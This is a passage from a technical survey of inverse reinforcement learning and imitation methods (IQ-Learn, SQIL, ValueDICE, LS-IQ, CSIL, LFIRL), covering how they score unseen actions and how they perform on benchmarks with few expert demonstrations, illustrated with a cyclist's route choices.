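r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

and its average over next states is r(s,a). The observer needs the next state to compute it, either from the environment or from a model of the dynamics. IQ-Learn's own policy doesn't need this step, because it comes straight from Q.

A separate reward is useful for training a new policy on another task. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, used the formula to learn how experts arrange the large blocks on a computer chip. They had only the finished layouts, so they assumed an order of placement and turned each layout into a demonstration with one step per block. The next state was easy to compute because it was the old layout plus the new block. They used IQ-Learn to learn a reward from 50 layouts of one chip, then trained a new policy on that reward with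 ordinary reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues compared this reward with one trained to prefer the expert's placement over a random one. The preference-based reward ranked the expert's placement first almost every time on the chip used for training, but did considerably worse on a very different chip. IQ-Learn's reward was less accurate than the preference-based one on the first chip but more accurate on the second. An excellent fit to the demonstrations therefore did not predict which reward would transfer better. Neither result shows the experts' aim at each step, because the order of the steps was an assumption.

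### Online and offline estimates

The term (1 − γ)V(s_0) depends only on starting states, and a few demonstrations contain only a few of those. When Garg and colleagues estimated it directly, the network overfitted its values at those states. They avoided this by estimating the term from steps throughout a run. This works because V depends only on the state, so by the same cancellation used in the derivation, the average of V(s) − γV(s') equals (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)] under the occupancy measure of any policy with the same starting states.

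The online estimator draws half of these steps from the policy's buffer and half from the expert, the mixture that worked best in the paper's experiments. The offline estimator uses only the expert's steps. The identity holds exactly for a complete occupancy measure, but only approximately for a few dozen steps from one demonstration.

In theory, both estimators give the same number, but the learner's own steps let the network train on states the expert never reached. Garg and colleagues showed this in LunarLander by starting the lander near the top left of the screen, although the expert had always started near the top centre. The offline learner tended to fly off the screen, while the online learner moved sideways to the centre and then copied the expert's descent.

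Online training also departs from the theory. The derivation penalizes rewards only on the expert's data, but Garg and colleagues also penalize them on the policy's states in continuous control, which made learning more stable, and found this helpful in the shifted LunarLander test too. The extra penalty pulls Q(s,a) towards γV(s') on the policy's steps, so an action that leads back to a valuable state gets a high Q-value even if no demonstration contains it.

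The drawback is that the policy's closed form is no longer exact. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out in *LS-IQ* that the regularizer now depends on the policy. To minimize the new objective, the policy would have to maximize its reward and entropy plus a multiple of the squared reward, but the softmax of Q leaves out the squared term. They correct the policy update with an additional learned function, and they show that penalizing both sets of data keeps the best reward within fixed bounds.

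### Offline IQ-Learn as penalized cloning

When all the data come from the expert, the objective simplifies further. The first term contains −γV*(s') and the estimate of the starting value contributes +γV*(s'), so they cancel. What remains is the average of Q(s,a) − V*(s), minus the penalty. But the softmax formula says that

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − log Σ_{a'} exp Q(s,a') = Q(s,a) − V*(s)

This is the log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, the same quantity that behavioural cloning maximizes. The offline loss, which training minimizes, is therefore

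−E_{ρ_E}[ log π(a|s) ] + (1/4α) · E_{ρ_E}[ ( Q(s,a) − γ E_{s'} V*(s') )² ]

The second term pushes the Q-value of each recorded action towards the discounted value of the state that followed. It is the only part of the offline method that uses the environment's dynamics, and without it the method is plain cloning. Setting γ to zero removes the next state from the loss. When Garg and colleagues did this on CartPole with one demonstration, the return fell sharply during training, whereas training with γ = 0.99 was stable.

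The penalty also selects among Q-functions that have the same likelihood. Adding the same number to the Q-values of all actions in a state doesn't change the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that fitting the expert's action probabilities therefore determines Q only up to a separate constant for each state. These constants affect the implied reward. If the Q-values at the bridge all rise by 1, the reward for each action taken there also rises by 1, while the reward for a turn that leads to the bridge falls by γ. IQ-Learn picks the constants that keep squared rewards small, a convenient rule that isn't based on anything the cyclist did.

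*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) derives the same form of loss for training language models on example texts. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is the current text with the token added. Setting the weight on the penalty to zero gives plain cloning, and raising it gradually strengthens the regularization.

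In experiments on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that IRL-based training, including this method, matched or beat cloning on task performance and produced more varied text. They called the performance gains for one family of models small but notable. This suggests that the penalty can help even when the learner never generates text during training. But they began with a short period of pure cloning, so the results don't show how well the penalized loss works from the start.

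### One decision with two options

A single choice makes the effect of the penalty easy to calculate. Suppose the cyclist chooses once per evening between the river path (A) and the main street (B), and the ride then ends. With γ = 0 there is no future value, so the reward of each option equals its Q-value. Over ten evenings she chooses A nine times. With φ(x) = x − x²/4, IQ-Learn maximizes

0.9 · φ(Q_A) + 0.1 · φ(Q_B) − log( exp Q_A + exp Q_B )

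Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

0.9 · (1 − Q_A/2) = π(A)  and  0.1 · (1 − Q_B/2) = π(B)

The solution is Q_A ≈ 0.16 and Q_B ≈ −1.42, which gives a reward gap of 1.58 and a fitted policy that chooses A with probability 0.83 rather than 0.9. If she really chooses A 90% of the time, her true log-odds are log 9, or 2.20, so the penalty has shrunk the gap by more than a quarter. Collecting more evenings with the same proportions wouldn't change the shrinkage.

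This φ corresponds to α = 1. The data stay the same in every row of the table below, and only α changes.

| Strength of the penalty | Probability of A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (strong) | 0.64 | 0.06 | −0.52 | 0.58 |
| α = 1 | 0.83 | 0.16 | −1.42 | 1.58 |
| α = 10 (weak) | 0.89 | 0.21 | −1.89 | 2.10 |
| none (cloning) | 0.90 | not fixed | not fixed | 2.20 |

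The fitted rewards always order the two options correctly, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much the cyclist prefers the river. The signs don't mean much either, because in this example the penalty forces the average reward over her recorded choices to be zero. One option must therefore come out positive and the other negative, even if she enjoys both routes or dislikes both.

The weight on entropy also affects the scale. The example uses a weight of 1, but Garg and colleagues used values around 0.01 in many of their experiments. The policy then divides Q by 0.01 before applying the softmax, so a gap of 0.02 makes it choose the better option 88% of the time.

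With ten evenings, chance matters as much as the settings. A cyclist who chooses A 90% of the time will choose it exactly nine times with probability 0.39. She will choose it eight times with probability 0.19, and the fitted gap at α = 1 will then be 0.96 instead of 1.58. She will choose it on all ten evenings with probability 0.35.

In that last case, the fitted gap has no finite value. B never appears in the data, so the penalty doesn't apply to it, and Q_B remains only inside the logarithm, where lowering it always improves the objective. As Q_B falls without limit, the best Q_A approaches 0 and the probability of A approaches 1, even though the cyclist may still take the main street one evening in ten. Under plain gradient descent, the gap eventually grows by about 2.3 each time the training run becomes ten times longer, so its measured value depends on when training stopped.

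A single demonstration puts most states in this position, because the expert visits each of them once and takes one action there. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* reports an experiment in which a very thoroughly optimized behavioural clone gave the actions in the expert's data a probability of almost 1. Offline IQ-Learn's penalty does not always prevent this. For example, Q may be a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and the one recorded ride may never visit the same state twice. The likelihood leaves a free constant in each state, so the learner can work backwards from the end of the ride and choose constants that make the implied reward zero at every recorded step. This works for any policy, so the penalty vanishes and only the cloning objective is left. The policy then copies the ride perfectly, but the reward is the same at every step, as it is for a perfect copy in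 GAIL.

A neural network shares weights between states, so training can't adjust each constant separately. The rewards along the ride can therefore differ from zero, and the penalty can influence the policy. But those rewards depend on how the network generalizes as well as on what the cyclist did, and we can't separate the two effects using the demonstration alone.

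## Other Q-function methods and actions the expert never took

If the cyclist takes the river path on all ten recorded evenings, offline IQ-Learn lowers the Q-value of the main street without limit, although she may have had no reason to go that way. Every method that learns a Q-function has this problem in some form. The softmax compares all the actions in a state, so actions missing from the demonstrations also need values, which have to come from something other than the expert's behaviour.

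### SQIL: a reward of one or zero

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, do without a learned reward. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) puts the demonstrations in a replay buffer and gives every step in them a reward of 1. The learner then acts in the environment, and each of its own steps enters the buffer with a reward of 0. Soft Q-learning runs on batches that are half expert steps and half learner steps, with the loss

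E_expert[ (Q(s,a) − 1 − γV*(s'))² ] + λ · E_learner[ (Q(s,a) − γV*(s'))² ]

Here V* is the log-sum-exp of Q, as in IQ-Learn, and λ is usually 1.

An action with a reward of 0 can still have a high Q-value. Suppose the learner, in a simulated ride, strays onto a street one turn away from the river path. Turning back earns no reward at that step, but it leads to a state from which the learner can collect the expert's rewards, so its Q-value is higher than that of riding on. The learner can learn this even if it never reaches a recorded state, because it keeps replaying the expert's steps from the buffer. Reddy and colleagues tested such recoveries in a racing game by starting the car at right angles to the track, whereas the expert had always started parallel to it. Across their games and simulated robots, SQIL did better than cloning and was competitive with GAIL.

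The learner's steps get a reward of 0 even when they copy the expert exactly. If both turn left at the bridge, the buffer contains the same state-action pair with two different rewards. The squared error is smallest at their average, so with λ = 1 and only the current policy's steps in the buffer, the effective reward is

ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

This equals the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator. As the copy improves, the effective reward on the expert's pairs falls towards 1/2. Reddy and colleagues noticed this decay and found it harmless if training stopped once the loss had settled.

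They also show that SQIL is almost equivalent to a penalized form of cloning. Its gradient is proportional to that of the cloning loss plus a penalty on the squared implied reward at both the expert's and the learner's steps, apart from a term for the value of the starting state. SQIL is therefore closer to IQ-Learn than its fixed rewards suggest.

### ValueDICE: a divergence without fresh rollouts

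DAC's replay buffer saves environment steps but changes the distance that training minimizes. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, wanted to reuse data without that change. Their method, ValueDICE, minimizes the KL divergence from the policy's occupancy measure to the expert's, and starts from an identity that turns this divergence into an optimization problem:

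−KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = min_x  log E_{ρ_E}[ e^{x(s,a)} ] − E_{ρ_π}[ x(s,a) ]

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), up to a constant. It acts as a cost that is high where the policy visits more often than the expert does.

The second average still requires steps from the current policy. To remove it, ValueDICE writes x as a difference between successive values, ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')], where the policy chooses a'. As in IQ-Learn, these differences cancel over a whole ride, leaving only the start:

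max_π min_ν  log E_{ρ_E}[ exp( ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0,a_0)]

The function ν is a Q-function for costs, so lower values are better. Updating ν lowers the cost of the expert's recorded actions and raises the cost of the actions the current policy would take in the states that follow. Updating the policy moves it towards low-cost actions. The two updates push the same objective in opposite directions, which makes the policy an adversary of ν.

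The logarithm outside the first average biases the gradient when that average is estimated from small batches. Suppose two recorded steps are equally common and have e^x equal to 1 and 9. The exact gradient gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. With batches of one step, whichever step is drawn gets a weight of 1, so both weights average 0.5. Larger batches shrink this bias but don't remove it. Using only one recorded next state inside the exponential adds a second bias. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected neither bias and still got good results on their tasks.

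In theory, the reward for a state-action pair that the policy visits and the expert never does is log(0), or minus infinity. The derivation avoids this by assuming that the log-ratio stays within fixed bounds, but with only a handful of demonstrations, most pairs have an expert occupancy of exactly zero. Kostrikov and colleagues mix 10% of buffer data into both the expert's and the policy's distributions, and this share determines how strongly the method discourages an action the expert never took. If a pair is absent from the demonstrations and the policy visits it as often as it appears in the buffer, the policy's mixture gives it 10 times the probability that the expert's does, so the reward is −log 10, or about −2.3. With only 1% of buffer data, the reward would be about −4.6.

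Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object that this mixing removes the guarantee of recovering the expert's policy, because the divergence between the mixtures is only a lower bound on the original divergence. Kostrikov and colleagues seem to be right that the exact optimum doesn't change, since two mixtures with the same share of the same buffer data match only if the policy and the expert match. But training rarely reaches that optimum, and the divergence between the mixtures can be small even when the divergence between the policy and the expert is large.

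Sun and colleagues also point out that the cancellation is incomplete when an episode ends at step T, because a term weighted by γ^T remains. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.61 after 50 steps but almost zero after 1,000. Their alternative, SoftDICE, corrects for early endings and replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which needs no logarithm. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports that on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ValueDICE was sensitive to the type of demonstrations and could fail to learn the expert's policy.

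A small example from Kostrikov and colleagues shows what these methods do outside the data. The states form a ring, the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and the demonstrations cover only states 0, 1 and 2. ValueDICE learned an action for every state. From anywhere on the ring, it headed for states 1 and 2, then alternated between them. This is sensible for an imitator outside the demonstrated states, but an observer might conclude from the learned policy that the expert would travel half the ring to reach states 1 and 2. The demonstrations contain no evidence of that, and Kostrikov and colleagues call the problem of recovering the true expert outside the demonstrated states ill-defined.

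### LS-IQ: limits on the reward

Al-Hafez and colleagues derived the best reward when the penalty covers both the expert's and the policy's steps, as it does in IQ-Learn's online training, and built LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning) on the result. For a fixed policy and an equal mixture of the two kinds of data, each state-action pair contributes

(ρ_E − ρ_π) · r − (c/2) · (ρ_E + ρ_π) · r²

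to the objective, where c is the strength of the penalty. The derivative with respect to r is zero when ρ_E − ρ_π = c(ρ_E + ρ_π)r, so the best reward is

r* = (ρ_E − ρ_π) / ( c(ρ_E + ρ_π) )

Occupancies are never negative, so their difference can't be larger in size than their sum. The reward therefore stays between −1/c and 1/c.

IQ-Learn's expert-only penalty instead gives 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), which is at most 2α but has no lower limit. The table compares the two penalties for a pair where the policy's occupancy is 0.18, with α = 1 and c = 0.5 so that both have a maximum of 2.

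| Expert's occupancy | Reward with expert-only penalty | Reward with mixture penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | −4 | −1 |
| 0.006 | −58 | −1.87 |
| 0.0006 | −598 | −1.99 |
| 0 | no lower limit | −2 |

In the last row, only the mixture penalty still applies, because the policy visits the pair but the expert doesn't.

The best reward is also the average of 1/c and −1/c, weighted by how often the expert and the policy visit the pair. Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that, apart from an entropy term, LS-IQ's objective amounts to fitting those two fixed rewards, 1/c on the expert's steps and −1/c on the policy's. This makes it close to SQIL, with −1/c in place of 0. (Zhou and colleagues analyse a penalty of the same kind.)

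Al-Hafez and colleagues tuned c separately for each environment. They therefore chose the score of actions the expert never took based on how well the imitator performed. If neither the expert nor the policy visits a state-action pair, its reward can be anything because it doesn't affect the divergence.

LS-IQ also uses a fixed target for the Q-value of every recorded expert action, instead of computing a target from the next state. The target is 1/(c(1 − γ)), the Q-value if every expert step earned 1/c forever, which is 200 with c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. LS-IQ clips the other targets to the range from −200 to 200, which stops the Q-values from exploding. The fixed target improved performance considerably, although Al-Hafez and colleagues justify it only by intuition and acknowledge that it adds a bias towards the expert's data. The fixed target is a poor choice for an observer who wants to know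 which parts of the ride the cyclist enjoys, because waiting at a red light has the same target as riding along the river.

### Actions that end the run

IQ-Learn assigns zero value to everything after the end of an episode. With this convention and LS-IQ's fixed rewards at c = 0.5, a learner's step that ends the episode would have a target of −2, while continuing to behave unlike the expert could have a value as low as −200. Such a learner would therefore do better to end the episode at once, for example by falling over.

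DAC solved this by learning a reward for the absorbing state. LS-IQ calculates the value directly, as if the final reward continued forever. The target becomes −200 when the learner ends an episode and 200 when the expert does. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the change on a task in which a point had to reach a green area without touching a red one, which would end the episode. The expert never entered the red area. The learner reached the goal consistently with LS-IQ's treatment of endings but not with IQ-Learn's.

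On Humanoid, a simulated walking body with many joints, some training runs failed without the correction. Steps that ended an episode had average Q-values between −2 and −6, and in the failed runs, steps that kept the body upright had Q-values about as low or lower. With the correction, the value of ending an episode fell to −200 and the learner succeeded.

This correction helps an imitator, but it also exaggerates the default. Suppose a simulated ride ends if the cyclist falls into the river or stops at a friend's house, and the recordings contain neither event. Once the learner has tried both, both events have the same target of −200.

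### A cloned policy as the starting reward

SQIL and LS-IQ need the learner's own steps to give unseen actions a low reward. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, get a reward from cloning alone. Their method, CSIL, first trains a clone π, then compares it with a prior policy p that chooses uniformly at random:

r(s,a) = τ · [ log π(a|s) − log p(a|s) ]

Here τ sets the scale of the rewards. If the clone takes the river path 90% of the time and the main street 10%, and τ = 1, the rewards are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The gap is 2.20, which is the full log-odds of her choices, whereas IQ-Learn's penalty shrank the gap in the same example.

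The formula comes from running the soft policy backwards. If a policy is optimal for a reward r_true plus a bonus for staying close to p, then

τ · log( π(a|s)/p(a|s) ) = r_true(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

The right-hand side is the true reward plus the change in discounted value between one state and the next. Adding this change, called potential shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged under the same dynamics. The clone is therefore already optimal for its own reward, so further training can improve it without first undoing what it has learned. But its reward is linked to the true reward only if the clone matches the expert's policy, which a few demonstrations can't guarantee.

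Watson and colleagues intend the reward to have three ranges:

- zero or above for the expert's actions in recorded states
- below zero for other actions in recorded states
- exactly zero for every action in states the expert never visited.

The last range holds only if the clone returns to the random prior away from the data, so that π and p cancel. Ordinary neural networks don't reliably do this. They may assign high probability to an action in a state unlike any in the demonstrations, and the formula would then reward that action. CSIL therefore uses a network with periodic functions in a wide final layer, which makes its predictions revert to the prior far from the data.

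For the cyclist, turning onto the main street from the bridge gets a negative reward. If no recording covers that street, every action on it gets zero. The learner still has a reason to return to the recorded route, which earns positive rewards. Zero is a milder default than LS-IQ's −1/c, but it comes from the network's design, not from anything she did.

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied this approach to pi-0.5, a large robot-control model from Physical Intelligence. They froze the large model, cloned a smaller policy from the demonstrations and averaged the actions of the two. They then trained only the smaller policy. In a more common design, the smaller policy learns a correction to the large model's action, but this gave a poor reward. Scherer and colleagues think the corrections reflected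 the large model's errors more than the expert's behaviour, which made it hard to learn a reward that distinguished expert actions from others.

Their method kept or improved the large model's performance on six simulated manipulation tasks and reached a success rate of at least 90% on five. It also learned a task on a real robot with less than 30 minutes of interaction. This was not a test with few demonstrations, because the simulated tasks had datasets of 200 episodes each. However, most of those came from software that expanded 10 original demonstrations. The experiments measured task success, which doesn't show whether the reward is right about actions that no demonstrator took.

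### Q-score matching: slopes around the expert's actions

When a steering angle differs slightly from the expert's, a method has to estimate how much worse it is. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this partly with a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and removes noise step by step until the action resembles the expert's. To do this, the policy learns the score, the slope of log π(a|s) as the action changes. Under the soft model with a uniform prior, this slope equals the slope of Q divided by the weight on entropy, because the value of the state doesn't depend on the action.

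Their method, LFIRL, works in three stages:

1. Train a Q-network so that its slopes match the diffusion policy's score, then estimate the soft value of each state.
2. Estimate an offset for each state, because slopes show which actions are better but not how good the state is overall.
3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the reward.

The order removes the usual loop in which reward and policy keep changing each other. Chen and colleagues report that LFIRL trained two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives, and that its rewards were as good as or better than those of the leading methods. The four benchmarks were a maze, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand with a pen, and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place.

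The first stage also makes an assumption about actions the expert didn't take. Training adds a penalty unless the Q-value of a slightly altered action is below that of the expert's action by at least a chosen margin. The penalty applies only to actions near the expert's, because a state may have several good actions. In Push-T, for instance, the agent can go around either side of the block. This restriction is sensible, but the margin still treats small differences as mistakes. If the cyclist rides a metre from the kerb, training pushes towards a lower value for riding ten centimetres further out, even if she doesn't care about the difference.

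### Unseen words

The same question arises for language models at every word. In the version of IQ-Learn that Wulfmeier and colleagues applied to text, the example contains one next token at each position, and every other token in the vocabulary is an action the writer didn't take. The likelihood part of the loss raises the Q-value of the written token relative to all the others. If the writer chose "big", this lowers the relative Q-value of "large" as well as those of words that would make no sense, although the writer might have been equally happy with "large".

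In a collection of many texts, the word "large" will appear in many similar sentences, so the network can learn that it is a good alternative. A few texts by one person contain far fewer such examples, so a model trained on them may learn to avoid a word that the person likes but had no occasion to write.

### What an untaken action tells an observer

The table lists the defaults. For methods that depend on the learner's steps, the entries apply to actions the learner has tried. All entries are rewards except LFIRL's, which concern Q-values.

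| Method | Other actions in a state the expert visited | Actions in a state the expert never visited |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0, against 1 for the expert's steps | 0 |
| IQ-Learn, expert-only penalty | no lower limit | no lower limit |
| ValueDICE with 10% buffer data | about −2.3 | about −2.3 |
| LS-IQ | −1/c | −1/c |
| CSIL | below zero | 0 |
| LFIRL | lower by a chosen margin, if close to the expert's action | extrapolated from the diffusion policy |

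These defaults help an imitator because, with no other information, returning to the expert's route is safer than experimenting. But they make an observer mistake missing evidence for dislike, because an action the target had no occasion to take gets the same score as one it avoids.

Suppose roadworks closed the main street throughout the recorded weeks. Unless the state records the closure, the demonstrations look the same as if the street had been open and the cyclist had avoided it every evening. LS-IQ gives the turn onto it a score of −1/c in both cases. This also depends on the learner's exploration, because a turn the learner never tries has no fixed score.

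The evidence against an action should depend on how often the target could have taken it. If the main street was open on ten evenings and she never used it, an observer can say with 95% confidence that she chooses it less than 26% of the time, provided her choices on different evenings are independent. Under the softmax with β = 1, that means the river path's Q-value is at least 1.05 higher. After only one evening, the upper limit is 95%, so she might strongly prefer the main street. If the street was closed every evening, the recordings put no limit on how much she likes it.

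## Measured performance with few demonstrations

A method can give arbitrary values to streets the cyclist never tried and still produce an imitator that follows her route home. Most benchmarks test only the imitator, by comparing its average return with the expert's under the true reward, which the learner never receives.

### IQ-Learn's results in 2021

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The bodies were Hopper, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Ant. For each body, they trained an expert with SAC on the true reward and recorded 30 of its runs. The learner received one or ten complete runs, including the actions, and could practise in the simulator. The table gives average returns.

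| Body | GAIL, 1 run | GAIL, 10 runs | ValueDICE, 1 run | ValueDICE, 10 runs | IQ-Learn, 1 run | IQ-Learn, 10 runs | Cloning, 10 runs | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,322 | 3,312 | 3,399 | 3,546 | 3,529 | 1,345 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,280 | 3,836 | 4,840 | 5,077 | 5,154 | 2,701 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,417 | 3,843 | 4,384 | 5,134 | 5,212 | 3,730 | 5,274 |
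| Ant | 2,299 | 3,997 | 1,806 | 4,507 | 4,363 | 4,683 | 2,272 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 372 | 645 | 2,001 | 5,227 | 5,288 | 2,057 | 5,313 |

With one demonstration, IQ-Learn reached at least 92% of the expert's return on every simulated body, and nine more made a clear difference only on Ant. ValueDICE depended much more on the extra demonstrations, and its return on Ant rose from 1,806 with one to 4,507 with ten. The number of demonstrations needed for a task can therefore depend heavily on the method. GAIL probably failed on Humanoid for some reason other than a lack of demonstrations, because ten barely improved its return. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't use the simulator, scored 2,057 with ten.

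The results for one run are averages without a measure of spread, so occasional failures could go unnoticed. With ten runs, IQ-Learn's returns had a spread of 15 to 85 points, depending on the body, while GAIL's had a spread of about 1,000 on HalfCheetah. The stopping point also matters, because on HalfCheetah with one run, ValueDICE began to overfit after about 100,000 updates, whereas IQ-Learn stayed close to the expert. The choice of expert may also have helped IQ-Learn, because its policy update comes from SAC, the algorithm that trained the expert.

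The offline tests used much less data. Garg and colleagues drew 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 runs from a pool of 1,000 and thinned them by keeping only some of the steps. They repeated each test with ten random seeds, drawing new runs each time so that the result did not depend on one lucky demonstration, and measured each policy over 300 new episodes. With one thinned run, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole, which are both among the easiest tasks in the field. On CartPole, keeping every 20th step of a 500-step run leaves only 25 state-action pairs.

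With 20 demonstrations on Atari, IQ-Learn scored 98% of the expert's average on Space Invaders and Seaquest and 70% on BeamRider, and it beat the expert on Qbert. Garg and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations on Atari, so these results don't show how well the method would do with fewer.

### A less successful re-run

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ran IQ-Learn's official code on four of the same bodies. For each body, they used one complete run as the demonstration, from D4RL, a public collection of robot-control data. The table puts the two sets of results on a common scale, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of the expert that supplied the demonstration.

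| Method | Tested by | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Garg and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| IQ-Learn | Yang and colleagues | 76 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| GAIL | Garg and colleagues | 92 | 62 | 76 | 50 |
| GAIL | Yang and colleagues | 7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| DAC | Garg and colleagues | 94 | 81 | 78 | 32 |
| DAC, without the expert's actions | Yang and colleagues | 97 | 70 | 42 | 97 |

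In the re-run, IQ-Learn was hardly better than a random policy on three of the four simulated robots. GAIL's performance also collapsed, but DAC scored three times as high on Ant as it had in 2021, even though it was no longer given the expert's actions. Both papers used one complete run by the expert, so the amount of expert data can't explain these differences.

Tuning may explain some of these results. Yang and colleagues mostly kept the default settings of the published code. Garg and colleagues found that a policy learning rate of 0.00003 kept training stable on complex bodies, while a rate ten times higher could work better on simpler ones such as HalfCheetah. They also found the Wasserstein version of IQ-Learn harder to stabilize on complex tasks, and reported only the χ² version for those tasks. Yang and colleagues class IQ-Learn as a Wasserstein method. If they ran that version,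 some instability was likely.

Orsini and colleagues found that putting all observations on a common scale often changed performance much more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. The scaling helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

GAIL's performance probably collapsed because it had too little practice. Yang and colleagues allowed each method a million steps in the simulator, and GAIL can need 25 million. This explanation fits IQ-Learn less well, because IQ-Learn reuses its steps. Four other methods that reuse old steps did no better on average with two million steps.

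IQ-Learn's treatment of episode endings is another known weakness, but it can't be the main reason for the poor results in the re-run. IQ-Learn scored 3 on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, and did far better on Hopper, where episodes end when the robot falls.

Access to the expert's actions may also have affected the results. Yang and colleagues focused on learning from states alone and gave actions only to methods that require them. IQ-Learn has a version that works without actions. In Garg and colleagues' own test on Hopper with one run, that version closed 71% of the gap between a random policy and the expert, close to the 76% in the re-run. They published no such test for the other three bodies.

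When Yang and colleagues re-ran IQ-Learn with only every tenth pair of successive states, its score on Hopper fell from 86 to 60 on D4RL's scale, where 100 is a reference expert's score. IQ-Learn also scored zero on a task in which a simulated ant must navigate a U-shaped maze.

The re-run suggests that IQ-Learn can't be relied on to work with default settings and a new demonstration, though it doesn't refute the 2021 results. Yang and colleagues had a rival method of their own, as did the researchers who tested GAIL and ValueDICE in 2021. They also could not reproduce LS-IQ's published results on their machine, which they attributed to a probable mismatch of software versions, so they copied its average of 88 from the LS-IQ paper.

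### Fewer steps than one run

In *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Jung, Lee and Yoon (2024) gave several methods only 100 of the expert's state-action pairs, less than one full run. GAIL's average return on Ant was 4,198, compared with 2,299 in Garg and colleagues' test, which used ten times as many pairs. The experts were different, so the returns aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that the implementation can matter more than the amount of expert data.

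The 100 pairs may also be more varied than 100 consecutive steps. Jung and colleagues define them as independent draws from the expert's behaviour, so they can come from any part of a run.

One method adds two tasks to GAIL's training. In the first, a network learns to predict features of the next state from the current state and action. In the second, the networks that produce these features learn to give similar outputs when some numbers in a state or action are replaced with those from another step. Both tasks use the policy's rollouts, so they need no extra expert data. The discriminator then uses these features, instead of the raw states and actions, to compare the expert with the policy.

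| Method, with 100 pairs | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 932 | 1,875 | 536 |
| SQIL | −141 | −238 | 283 |
| GAIL | 4,198 | 2,035 | 3,513 |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 4,555 | 5,416 | 3,528 |

Most of the improvement over GAIL came from HalfCheetah. GAIL's scores there had a spread of 2,385, larger than their average, so it probably learned to run in some trials and failed in others. The new method's spread was 204, which suggests that the extra training made success more reliable rather than improving every imitator a little.

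On Ant, each task lowered GAIL's return when used alone, from 4,198 to 3,330 with the prediction task and to 2,244 with the swapping task. Using both tasks together raised it to 4,555. A method that looks efficient with little data may therefore depend on details such as which tasks are combined.

Jung and colleagues also reduced the number of pairs. On all three bodies, performance fell only slightly as the number was cut to 20, but it dropped sharply at ten. Twenty pairs is very little expert data, although the learner could still practise in the simulator.

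### One run or a thousand

Yang and colleagues introduced LWAIL (latent Wasserstein adversarial imitation learning), which learns from states alone. The usual limit on a discriminator's steepness relies on the straight-line distance between states, which can be misleading. Two spots on opposite banks of a river may be thirty metres apart on a map but a kilometre apart for a cyclist who has to use the bridge. LWAIL learns a representation in which distance reflects how states lead to one another.

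Before imitation begins, random behaviour in the simulator supplies 10,000 pairs of successive states. From these, LWAIL trains a function that estimates how often an agent that starts in state s and heads for a goal z will visit another state s₊, with later visits discounted:

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that represents the current state, ψ(s₊) represents the later state, and the matrix T(z) depends on the goal. LWAIL keeps only φ and holds it fixed from then on. A discriminator f learns to give low scores to the expert's steps and high scores to the policy's, using φ in place of the raw states. The policy's reward for a step from s to s' is

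r(s,s') = sigmoid( −f(φ(s), φ(s')) )

The policy then trains for a million steps, with regular updates to the discriminator. The table uses D4RL's scale, and its last row gives the score of the single recorded run.

| Expert data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| 5 runs | 107.4 | 92.0 | 107.1 | 88.4 | 98.7 |
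| 10 runs | 108.1 | 92.2 | 106.6 | 89.4 | 99.1 |
| Whole dataset (a million steps) | 109.2 | 94.1 | 104.6 | 90.7 | 99.7 |
| Score of the single recorded run | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |

Using about a thousand times as much expert data raised the average by only 0.6 points. This gain is too small to mean much, since the average fell by more than three points when Yang and colleagues used a larger set of random data.

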